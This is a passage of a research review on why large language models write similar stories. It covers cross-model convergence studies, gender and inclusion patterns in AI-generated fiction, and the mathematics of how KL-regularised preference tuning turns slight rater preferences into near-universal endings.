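*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) did compare human-written stories with each other. It used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from premises that others post. For each prompt, the study took two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Unlike the human authors in StoryScope, these writers had seen the prompt. Ten models then wrote two stories each per prompt. They included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, three open models of around 30 billion parameters, and three training stages of a small Olmo model.

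Human judges read a reference story and two candidates, and picked the candidate whose narrative (theme, course of events and outcome) was closer to the reference. They had to ignore style, setting and names. One judge in India and one in Nigeria read each of 100 such triplets, and they agreed on 86% of them. When the reference was by one model and the candidates were by a human and another model, the judges picked the other model's story 91% of the time.

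For the full set of 53,240 triplets, GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and a program picked the candidate whose summary was closer to the reference's. Its choices matched the human judges' 82% of the time. If people and models drew their stories from the same range, each candidate would win about half of its comparisons. For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model won 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference was a human story, a second human story won only 31% of the time, so a human story usually resembled a model's story more than another person's.

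Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" narrative, which is close to individual human stories but lacks the variety among them. This sounds paradoxical, but it follows from geometry. Imagine stories as points scattered around a centre $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and let *X* and *Y* be stories by two people working independently. Then

$$E\lVert X - Y\rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad E\lVert X - \mu\rVert^2 = \sigma^2$$

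A model that always wrote the most typical human story would be closer, on average, to each person's story than people's stories are to one another. Its stories would vary far too little, but each would resemble what people write. A value added by tuning should instead pull the stories away from the typical human story, towards endings that people seldom choose.

The small Olmo models do sit away from the centre. In a separate comparison, Thennal and Hatzel had GPT-5 judge the triplets directly and kept only its most confident verdicts. A second human story won half the time against the small Olmo models, compared with 7% against the four leading models. The Olmo stories resembled one another but not the human ones. This could equally reflect values or the limited skill of a 7-billion-parameter model.

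The human judges' choices give only weak support for the mean narrative. Only 11 of their triplets compared a human story and a model story for similarity to a human reference. The judges chose the model's story in 8 of these, and random choices would favor the model at least that often about one time in nine. The finding therefore rests mainly on GPT-5's judgments.

### Seventy models and a river

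The broadest study of convergence deals mostly with texts shorter than stories. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

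Whether 0.8 is high depends on how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a rough length and a tone, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs that answered one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different requests. Of these same-request pairs, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, even though that study used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The stricter comparison therefore still shows some convergence, but far less than the comparison with different requests suggested.

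Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. It appears in 90% of the original models' answers, but without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether that is too often.

Models' choices of single words can be compared with people's. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers, whereas 31% of American students named oak first in a survey from around 2004. The models were more concentrated than the students in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Even with one vote per model, the favourite answer took 75% of the votes on average, compared with 34% among people. The tasks weren't identical, because the students had been listing as many examples as they could. But the comparison doesn't depend on embeddings,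 and it is good evidence that models from different companies can agree much more than people do.

### How much the prompt dictates

Any two stories about a bear and a seal will have something in common. To see how much, Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, reanalysed 51,240 StoryScope stories, one by each of five models for 10,248 prompts. The audit uses 213 features covering matters such as plot, character and the order of events. For each pair of models, it compares $D_{\text{same}}$, the average distance between their stories for the same prompt, with $D_{\text{matched}}$, the average distance between their stories for different prompts on similar subjects:

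$$RCI = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

The index averages 0.41, so two models' stories are about 41% closer when written from the same prompt than from similar prompts.

Sedaghat Payam calls this residual convergence but warns that it isn't independent of the prompt. It is better understood as a measure of the prompt's influence, because habits that the models bring to every story reduce both distances. If all five models wrote about the festival whatever the prompt, the two distances would be equal and the index would be zero, despite total convergence. The index also has to shrink as the comparison prompts become more like the original. It fell to 0.25 when Sedaghat Payam kept only the 690 prompts with a close match, and to 0.17 under a stricter limit.

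A value of 0.41 therefore means that the details of a StoryScope prompt make the models' stories much more alike than its general subject alone would, as one might expect of prompts reconstructed from finished stories.

Another experiment by Thennal and Hatzel gives better evidence about habits that don't depend on the prompt. They repeated the comparison with triplets of stories that each answered a different prompt. When the reference was a model's story, GPT-5 still usually matched it with another model's. But it chose the human story in up to 32% of these comparisons, compared with at most 4% when the stories shared a prompt. The remaining resemblance may not be in the plots, because GPT-5, unlike the human judges, was told to compare style and setting as well.

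The audit also raises doubts about the StoryScope features themselves, which come from Gemini's answers to questions about each story. Sedaghat Payam reviewed AI-suggested labels for 14 features in 400 stories, without seeing the prompts, the names of the models or Gemini's answers. On the same 40 prompts and the same features, the index was 0.38 with Gemini's answers and 0.19 with the new ones. For 200 of the stories, the two sets of answers can be compared directly:

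| Feature | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| First-, second- or third-person narration | 85.5% |
| Single clear climax | 79.5% |
| Overall shape of the plot | 77.0% |
| Degree of closure | 34.5% |
| Whether causes are stated or implied | 29.0% |
| Whether the protagonist initiates or reacts | 28.5% |

Some of the disagreements are small differences on a graded scale. Gemini often chose a mixed answer where Sedaghat Payam chose a side, and a coder who favours mixed answers will make stories look more alike than they are. The new labels aren't definitive either, since they come from one person working from AI suggestions, and the two people who checked Gemini's answers for StoryScope mostly agreed with them. But closure and the protagonist's initiative are central to the claim that model stories end tidily through a character's own decision. The gap between human and model stories may well be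 real, because Gemini coded both, but the exact percentages for such features are less reliable than those for simpler ones.

### What agreement between companies can prove

If better measurements confirm that models from different companies favour the same endings, one possible explanation is that the companies instilled the same values. But the models may also have learned from the same books and websites, or one company may have trained its model on text written by another company's model. The companies may also have used raters with similar tastes, which need not reflect moral values.

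All four explanations predict convergence. Let *V* stand for shared values, *T* for one of the other causes, treated as a rival, and *C* for the observed convergence. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(V \mid C)}{P(T \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid V)}{P(C \mid T)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(T)}$$

If convergence is about equally likely under both explanations, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and observing convergence barely changes the odds.

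Models from different companies can probably produce similar stories without sharing any value. No company has a moral reason to favour oaks, yet Parikh found near-total agreement on them. When asked to pick a word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Similar endings therefore don't need a special moral explanation either.

Shared pretraining text can produce agreement before any rater is involved. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested base models from three developers (Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3). When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the start of a metaphor, all three models most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. The test covered only five topics and used small models. Even base models may also have learned some of these metaphors from other models, because recent web text contains plenty of chatbot output. Word frequency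 in the shared text doesn't explain every common answer. Parikh notes that "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but "carrot" makes up 92% of the vegetable answers.

Training on other models' output leaves more specific traces. Shared rare answers reveal more about a model's ancestry than shared common ones. Parikh found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their general habits would predict, although no single pair of models stood out. In fiction, an odd name that two models share would be better evidence of copying than a forgiveness scene, which they could easily have arrived at separately.

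Similar reward models could also lead different companies' models to the same ending by accident. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and compared them with scores from reward models and language models acting as judges. The scores tracked the human ratings less well when people rated the answers about equally. A reward model may therefore consistently favour one of several endings that people like equally, and companies with similar reward models would then converge on an ending that no group of people had preferred.

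Differences between models are often more informative than similarities, since a cause that all the models share can't explain them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built two of the models in Parikh's census from the same base, yet their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories, so training after the base must account for the differences. Later training might also explain GPT-5.4's habit of leaving reconciliations incomplete, but StoryScope includes no other model with the same base for comparison. If OpenAI had changed its guidelines on how stories should treat forgiveness, and only its models' endings had changed afterwards, that would be much better evidence of a value instilled by preference tuning than five companies' models all ending their stories with a hug.

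## Who appears in the stories: gender, sexuality and inclusion

Shared pretraining text could explain why different companies' models write similar endings, but it poorly explains stories full of female engineers. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) searched Dolma, the public text collection used to pretrain an early Olmo model, for gendered words in sentences about 220 occupations. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 of them. A model that only imitated this text would write mostly about men at work. If a model writes mostly about women, something later in its training is probably the cause.

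Developers also had a reason to want that change. Researchers have criticised gender stereotypes in language technology since at least 2016, and a company could easily have told its raters to mark down stories in which every doctor is a man. Inclusion is therefore more likely than any other default in AI fiction to come from deliberate tuning.

### Women in nearly every job

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write a story's opening and setting and to give the full name of its main character, whose occupation was specified. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, four versions of Gemini and four smaller open models. Each model wrote 7,950 stories, one in each of 75 separate conversations for each of 106 occupations. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and matched the researchers' hand labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories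 they checked.

Women made up roughly 65% to more than 80% of the main characters, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. Even lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women. On average, the share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics, and 19 to 35 points lower than in a 2003 study that asked people how male or female each occupation seemed to them.

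Neither benchmark is drawn from fiction, which doesn't have to match Bureau of Labor Statistics data. A better test of calibration would compare the models with human authors given the same request, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask any. The nearest substitute is a study, cited in *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023), that found male and female protagonists equally common in 1,333 novels from 2001 to 2015. By that standard the models write too many women, but the excess is much smaller than a comparison with the real share of carpenters who are women would suggest.

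### The same order of jobs

Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic looks at every pair of occupations. If two rankings put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The models' rankings scored between 0.46 and 0.74 against the human stereotype ratings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67, which means its ranking put about 84% of pairs in the same order as the human ratings.

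It may seem odd that a model can fill its stories with women and still follow the stereotype so closely. Suppose people think of 90% of carpenters, 60% of lawyers and 10% of nurses as men, and that tuning divides the odds of a male character by nine in every job:

| Job | Men, by stereotype | Odds of a man | Odds divided by nine | Men, in the stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 90% | 9 | 1 | 50% |
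| Lawyer | 60% | 1.5 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Nurse | 10% | 0.11 | 0.012 | 1% |

The average share of men falls from 53% to 22%, but the jobs stay in the same order, with carpenters still the most male group and nurses the least. Tau depends only on that order, so it is exactly 1. The share of women and the ranking of jobs can therefore have different causes. Pretraining may have taught the models which jobs people associate with men, and tuning may then have added women without removing that association.

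Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than they follow the real labour market. Tau was higher for the stereotype ratings in all ten models, but only by 0.03 to 0.12. The labour statistics are a cruder ranking to match because they combine some jobs that the ratings separate, such as "writer" and "author". The stereotyped order is well supported, but there is weaker support for the claim that the models match it more closely than they match the labour market.

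### Did tuning add the women?

Chen and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF caused the surplus of women, and they say they validated this by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model that predates intensive tuning of this kind. GPT-2 XL made 82% of its protagonists male. But it is also a much smaller model from 2019, trained on different text, and it never learned to answer requests, so tuning is only one possible cause of the difference.

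Thaler and colleagues ran a better test because they compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. They generated more than three million short texts about people in the 220 occupations and kept those whose gendered words all referred to one gender. They compared the share of female texts with the share of female words in Dolma. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

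| Version | All occupations | Architecture and engineering | Construction and extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −8.5 | −7.1 | −7.3 |
| After SFT | +10.5 | +20.7 | +4.9 |
| After DPO | +27.1 | +50.9 | +10.0 |

As in *Narrative Flattening*, the comparison between the base model and the SFT version is the least controlled, because the base model completed sentences while the SFT and DPO versions responded to requests to describe a person. But the SFT and DPO versions had the same prompts and pretraining, so the further rise of almost 17 points must come from preference tuning. The texts are job profiles and descriptions, not stories, and the model is small and old, but this result is still much stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-2 XL.

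DPO also affected some jobs more than others, as in the carpenter example. It raised the share of female characters by about 30 points in architecture and engineering but only 5 in construction, where there was plenty of room for more women. A general preference for female characters should have produced a larger increase in construction. The pattern looks more like the familiar campaign to get women into science and engineering, although the preference data may simply have had more to do with engineers than with construction workers.

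It is unclear whether anyone intended this. In the preference data for this model, both the accepted and the rejected answers mentioned men more than women, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. DPO learns from the contrast between the two, so it can push a model towards mentioning women more even when the accepted answers still favour men. Thaler and colleagues think this may have happened here. The contrast could have arisen without any judge caring about gender, if the better-written answers also happened to use more balanced language.

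The surplus of women could also be an accident of naming. Chen and colleagues inferred gender from names, and models reuse a small number of names. A model that often calls its protagonist Elara will write about many women, whether or not tuning instilled any values concerning women. Counting distinct names could help separate these cases, which counting female characters alone can't do.

### Where the women disappear

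A model that had learned to value women's visibility should show this in stories that aren't about jobs. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story about a talking animal in up to three sentences. In one version, a bear announces that it must go to the river. The prompts varied the animal and the destination and never indicated the animal's gender. The researchers checked which pronouns the models used for the animal in 23,800 continuations. For comparison, 1,327 people had completed almost the same story for *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet.

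| Writer | Feminine | Masculine | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Average of six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

Dogs were female in only 19 of 3,400 stories. Finkley and colleagues say that people were six times as likely as models to write a female animal. But people were given only the river version, in which models made the animal female 2.8% of the time, so the ratio is closer to five. The respondents were also self-selected readers of one website and may be more alert to gender than most people, though neither caveat comes close to explaining the gap.

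Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned their models towards neutral language as a guardrail, and that this hides a male default instead of correcting it. The claim about tuning is speculative, because "it" is ordinary English for an animal and human writers also avoided gendered pronouns almost half the time. But the male default is clear. Among animals given a gender, about one in twenty was female in the models' stories, compared with one in four in the human ones.

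GPT-4o, which is in both studies, wrote mostly women when asked about professionals and almost no females when asked about animals. Species doesn't fully explain the difference. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for simple stories that a child could understand, with no other conditions. They counted gendered names and words for all the characters, not just the protagonist. Male terms made up about 72% of the total for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-4o mini, another model that Chen and colleagues had found to favour women. One small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was close to balanced.

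The surplus of women therefore seems to depend on the request mentioning an occupation. One would expect this if developers, or the data they used, had corrected for the well-known complaint that models assume doctors and engineers are men, but not if tuning had instilled a general preference for including women. If there is a tuned value here, it is narrower, such as "don't assume that a professional is a man".

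### Present, but portrayed how?

Counting the women in stories doesn't show how the stories portray them. An early experiment by Beguš illustrates this, although the models it tested are now outdated. In June 2019, before chatbots were widely available, 250 American crowdworkers wrote stories from one of two prompts. In both prompts a human creates an artificial human, but in one the creator falls in love with it and in the other someone else does. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 40 stories from the same prompts.

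The scientist who creates an artificial human is traditionally a man. The creator was a woman in only 10% of the human-written stories, compared with 21 of GPT-4's 40 (52.5%). Same-sex relationships appeared in 7.3% of the human-written stories and in 10 of GPT-4's 40 (25%), but only one of those ten was between men. GPT-3.5 wrote no same-sex relationships and very few female creators, often leaving its characters' gender unspecified, as the prompts did.

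Beguš infers that GPT-4 had extra training to make it more egalitarian. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was also preference-tuned, so tuning in general can't explain the difference. The sample is also small, and not all of the stories were independent. One GPT-4 story about a polyamorous relationship carried over into the next, which Beguš generated in a separate chat but in the same window.

The descriptions were less progressive than the casting. The GPT stories described artificial men and artificial women as intelligent 21 times each. But they mentioned the women's beauty 19 times and the men's only 3 times, and there weren't six times as many women. *Pygmalion*-style plots may encourage this, since the original myth is about a sculptor who falls in love with a beautiful statue. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) found a similar pattern across a much wider range of plots, in stories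 that GPT-3.5 and Reddit users wrote from the same prompts. Both portrayed female protagonists as more pleasant but less powerful than male ones, and associated them more with appearance and less with intellect. Since the human writers had the same habits, the model could have picked them up in pretraining.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) looked for such stereotypes in newer models. The researchers asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, told by a parent, grandparent or other narrator to a daughter or a son. The prompts also named one of 35 countries as the family's origin. After removing refusals and failed attempts, the researchers had 62,873 stories. In these, they counted words from existing psychological dictionaries of agency (action and achievement) and communion (warmth and relationships).

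Stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than comparable stories for daughters. Words for assertiveness were 19% more common in the sons' stories, and words for sociability were 14% less common. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance leaned more toward agency for sons than for daughters, though in one model the difference was too small to be sure of.

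These differences are consistent but small. A 150-word story for a son has about 0.4 more agency words than one for a daughter, or roughly two extra words in every five stories. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories. Their judgments of warmth matched the word counts fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but their judgments of agency hardly did (0.25). So the study shows a shift in vocabulary more clearly than in what the characters do. It varied the listener's gender, not the protagonist's. It also had no human stories for comparison, so parents' stories may well show the same differences or larger ones.

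The shift may survive preference tuning partly because it is small. A rater reading one story can see that the surgeon is a woman, but not that stories for boys contain 0.4 more words like "brave", because that pattern appears only across thousands of stories. Preference tuning would then correct only the stereotypes that are visible in a single answer. No one has tested this directly, but it would fit both the surplus of female professionals and the persistence of gendered descriptions.

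### Same-sex couples, ethnicity and disability

GPT-4 included same-sex couples in its stories about artificial humans, but the prompt was already about an unconventional relationship, so these stories don't show that models include such couples everywhere. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) used more ordinary situations, such as two American romantic partners going on a date. In 2023 they collected 500,000 short texts from five models, including GPT-4, and concluded that the models tended to omit, subordinate or stereotype queer characters, as well as women and members of racial minorities.

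Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. Same-sex couples became more common when the opening words made the nurse a man, but not when they made the nurse explicitly a woman. Sometimes the model began with a nurse and "his partner" and then made the nurse the woman in the couple. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, but it suggests that some of the gay characters in AI fiction may reflect a stereotype about male nurses more than an effort to include gay men.

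Evidence on ethnicity is harder to collect because stories often don't mention it. None of the 80 GPT stories that Beguš read mentioned a character's ethnicity. When asked afterwards about one heroine, GPT-4 described her as half Irish, to reflect her passionate spirit, and half African, to reflect her resilience. The human stories seem more diverse only because a questionnaire asked the writers to give their characters a race.

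Shieh and colleagues inferred characters' race from their first names, using Florida voter records. If 60% of the voters with a certain name described themselves as Black, a character with that name counted as 0.6 of a Black character. Half of the prompts involved unequal roles, such as a doctor and a patient in need of critical care. Readers from minorities were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to find their group in the subordinate role than to see it represented or empowered. Names are a crude measure of race, but an effect of this size is unlikely to be an artefact of the method. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) covered 25 occupations and found that gender representation was off by about 2%, while disparities by ethnicity exceeded 10%. If developers tried to diversify their models' characters, they seem to have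 had less success with ethnicity than with gender.

Naming an identity in the prompt guarantees that such a character appears, but it often narrows the story. According to *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024), stories about a "Chinese" girl tended to feature dynasties, dragons and traditional paintings. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) cites earlier research in which children's stories about non-Western children favoured traditional themes over modern ones. The heritage festivals in gpt-4o-mini's national stories follow the same pattern. *Unequal Voices* (2025) also found that models write identifiably different text both when playing a queer person and when talking to one.

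Disability is the biggest gap in this research. Shieh and colleagues covered race, gender and sexual orientation but not disability, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Beguš counted disabled characters. It remains an open question whether models include disabled characters more or less often than human authors do, and whether those characters have any role other than to inspire.

### The outsider who is welcomed

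Inclusion can also happen in the plot. A story about a lesbian scientist may end with her village driving her out, while one with an entirely conventional cast may end with the neighbours inviting a lonely widower to dinner. Counting characters by gender and sexuality would not reveal that only the widower's story resolves through inclusion.

The best evidence for this habit also comes from Beguš, in whose study the outsider is a machine. The human writers wrote about loneliness, grief, violence against the artificial humans and society's disapproval. The GPT stories nearly always described the relationship as unconventional and then endorsed it, often with a line such as "love knows no boundaries". Failed relationships were rare. Fifty stories that Beguš generated with Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's and also ended positively. But Beguš doesn't report how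 many endings accepted or rejected the relationship, so the size of the difference from the human stories is unclear.

The moral may also be more about technology than about outsiders. Stories in which people learn to love an artificial human could express enthusiasm for AI, in which case they would be a poor guide to how a model treats a refugee or a former prisoner. StoryScope's figures for acceptance don't settle this either, because they concern a character's inner change rather than a community's welcome.

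Inclusive endings can also have rather different morals, depending on whether outsiders are welcomed as they are or must first prove their usefulness. In one GPT-4 story, an inventor named Dr. Elara Morgan loves Aria, the artificial woman she has built, and a blackmailer threatens to expose them. The public accepts them only after they save countless lives by defeating his organisation, which was planning an army of obedient machines. Dr. Morgan is then hailed as a hero and Aria as a symbol of hope.

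A better experiment would vary the outsider and give human writers the same prompts. The newcomer to a village might be a refugee, a robot, a former prisoner or a swindler who plans to rob everyone. If a model had learned to value inclusion, the villagers in its stories should accept the refugee far more readily than the swindler. If they accepted all four, the endings would be stronger evidence of a preference for settled conclusions than of a view about who deserves to belong.

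## How a slight preference in training can become a near-universal ending

Preference tuning can turn a slight preference into an almost invariable habit. So if the villagers in a model's stories welcome the refugee 98 times out of 100, that count alone doesn't show that somebody involved in its training cared a great deal about welcoming refugees. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with only two possible endings, one where the characters reconcile and one where they part.

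### From votes to rewards

A reward model has to turn raters' votes into scores. The usual way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that gives every answer a number *r*, its reward. For two stories $y_1$ and $y_2$ written for the same prompt *x*, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}$$

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite vote gives the odds, which equal $e^{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}$. The difference between two rewards is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer the reconciliation in 60% of pairs, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reconciliation's reward is higher by ln 1.5, about 0.405. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave them unchanged.

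Developers train the reward model to give the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable. For simplicity, assume for now that every reconciliation story gets the same reward and every parting story gets 0.405 less.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

If developers trained the language model only to earn the highest average reward, it would do best by reconciling its characters every time, even if that ending scored only slightly higher than the others. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that such a model would always give an answer that 51% of raters prefer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this effect to the objective itself. Each reward depends on one prompt and one story, so a model loses no reward by telling everybody the same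 story.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The training objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

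Here π is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every story the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The developers choose β, which sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

With two endings, let *q* be the share of the reference model's stories that reconcile, *p* the share after tuning, and *d* the difference in reward. Leaving out a constant, the objective is

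$$J(p) = p\,d - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The first term grows with every extra reconciliation, and the second is the penalty. At the best value of *p*, a tiny further increase gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty, so the derivative is zero:

$$d - \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right] = 0$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

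In words, tuning multiplies the odds of a reconciliation by $e^{d/\beta}$. The same reasoning works for any number of possible stories:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a story's tuned probability is proportional to its reference probability times an exponential of its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sketches a proof of the general case and shows that the best solution is unique. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes, DPO directly fits a model of the same form, so the argument covers both main methods of preference tuning.

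### What a 60% preference does

Suppose half of the reference model's stories end in reconciliation, so the odds start at 1. If raters prefer reconciliation in 60% of pairs, $e^d$ is 1.5 and tuning multiplies the odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the share of stories that end in reconciliation after tuning, for this and two other levels of preference.

| Pairs in which raters prefer reconciliation | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
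|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model's stories match the votes. At β = 0.1 the odds of the preferred ending grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and partings nearly disappear. Raising the preferred ending's share from 50% to 98% increases the average reward by about 0.20. It also raises the KL divergence to about 0.61, but the penalty is only 0.06 when β is 0.1. At β = 1 the penalty would be 0.61, which is more than the gain in reward.

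The frequency of an ending therefore doesn't measure how strongly anyone valued it. A rate of 98% could come from a 60% preference at β = 0.1 or from a 98% preference at β = 1. To infer the votes from the stories, a researcher would need to know β and how often the reference model wrote each ending, and companies rarely publish either for their commercial models.

Much lower values of β also occur. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings make a concentrated output the correct solution of the training problem, and they cite 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that value, a reward difference of 0.005 multiplies the odds by 148. Raters with such a preference would choose the reconciliation in 50.1% of pairs, and no ordinary survey could distinguish that from indifference.

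*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because any answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some after tuning. Such answers do keep some probability, and partings still appear in about one story out of 59 in the 98% case. But if collapse means concentration on a few of the acceptable answers, keeping partings at that rate doesn't prevent it.

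The result also depends on how often the reference model already produces each ending. If 90% of its stories end in reconciliation and raters prefer *partings* in 60% of pairs, tuning at β = 1 lowers the share of reconciliations only to 86%. The model would still usually write the ending that its raters liked less. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it arises even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. GX-Chen and colleagues note that when two endings have equal rewards, changing β does not change the ratio between them, so any imbalance in the reference model remains.

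Collecting ten times as many votes would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but wouldn't change the 98%. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, these effects persist however much preference data there is, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, more examples from a population bring a model's variety closer to that population's.

An ending can become dominant even when raters don't prefer it. The example so far gave all reconciliation stories the same reward, but real stories differ. If one reconciliation story in ten has a good joke and gets a reward of 0.45, while the other nine get −0.05 and every parting story gets 0, raters comparing random pairs would choose reconciliations almost exactly half the time. Yet at β = 0.1 the tuned model would reconcile its characters in about 90% of stories, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few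 with high rewards. Nearly all of those reconciliation stories would contain a good joke, and the ending would have become more common only because the jokes appeared in stories that had it.

### When raters prefer the familiar

Typicality bias is a version of this problem in which what raters reward is familiarity. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\,\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

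The first part is the story's real merit. The second rises with the probability that a base model gives the text, which stands in for how familiar it is, and α is the weight that raters unknowingly give to familiarity. The last part depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives, for any two stories written for the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\gamma} e^{[r_{\text{true}}(y_1)-r_{\text{true}}(y_2)]/\beta}$$

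where γ is 1 + α/β. When the endings are equally good, the merit term cancels as well, and all that tuning does is raise the reference probabilities to the power γ. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6. An ending that the reference model writes 60% of the time then reaches

$$\frac{0.6^6}{0.6^6 + 0.4^6} \approx 92\%$$

although no rater likes the ending itself. The bias this takes is small. In a direct comparison, the familiar ending would win about 55% of the votes.

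To check whether raters have such a bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each answer. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5). An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

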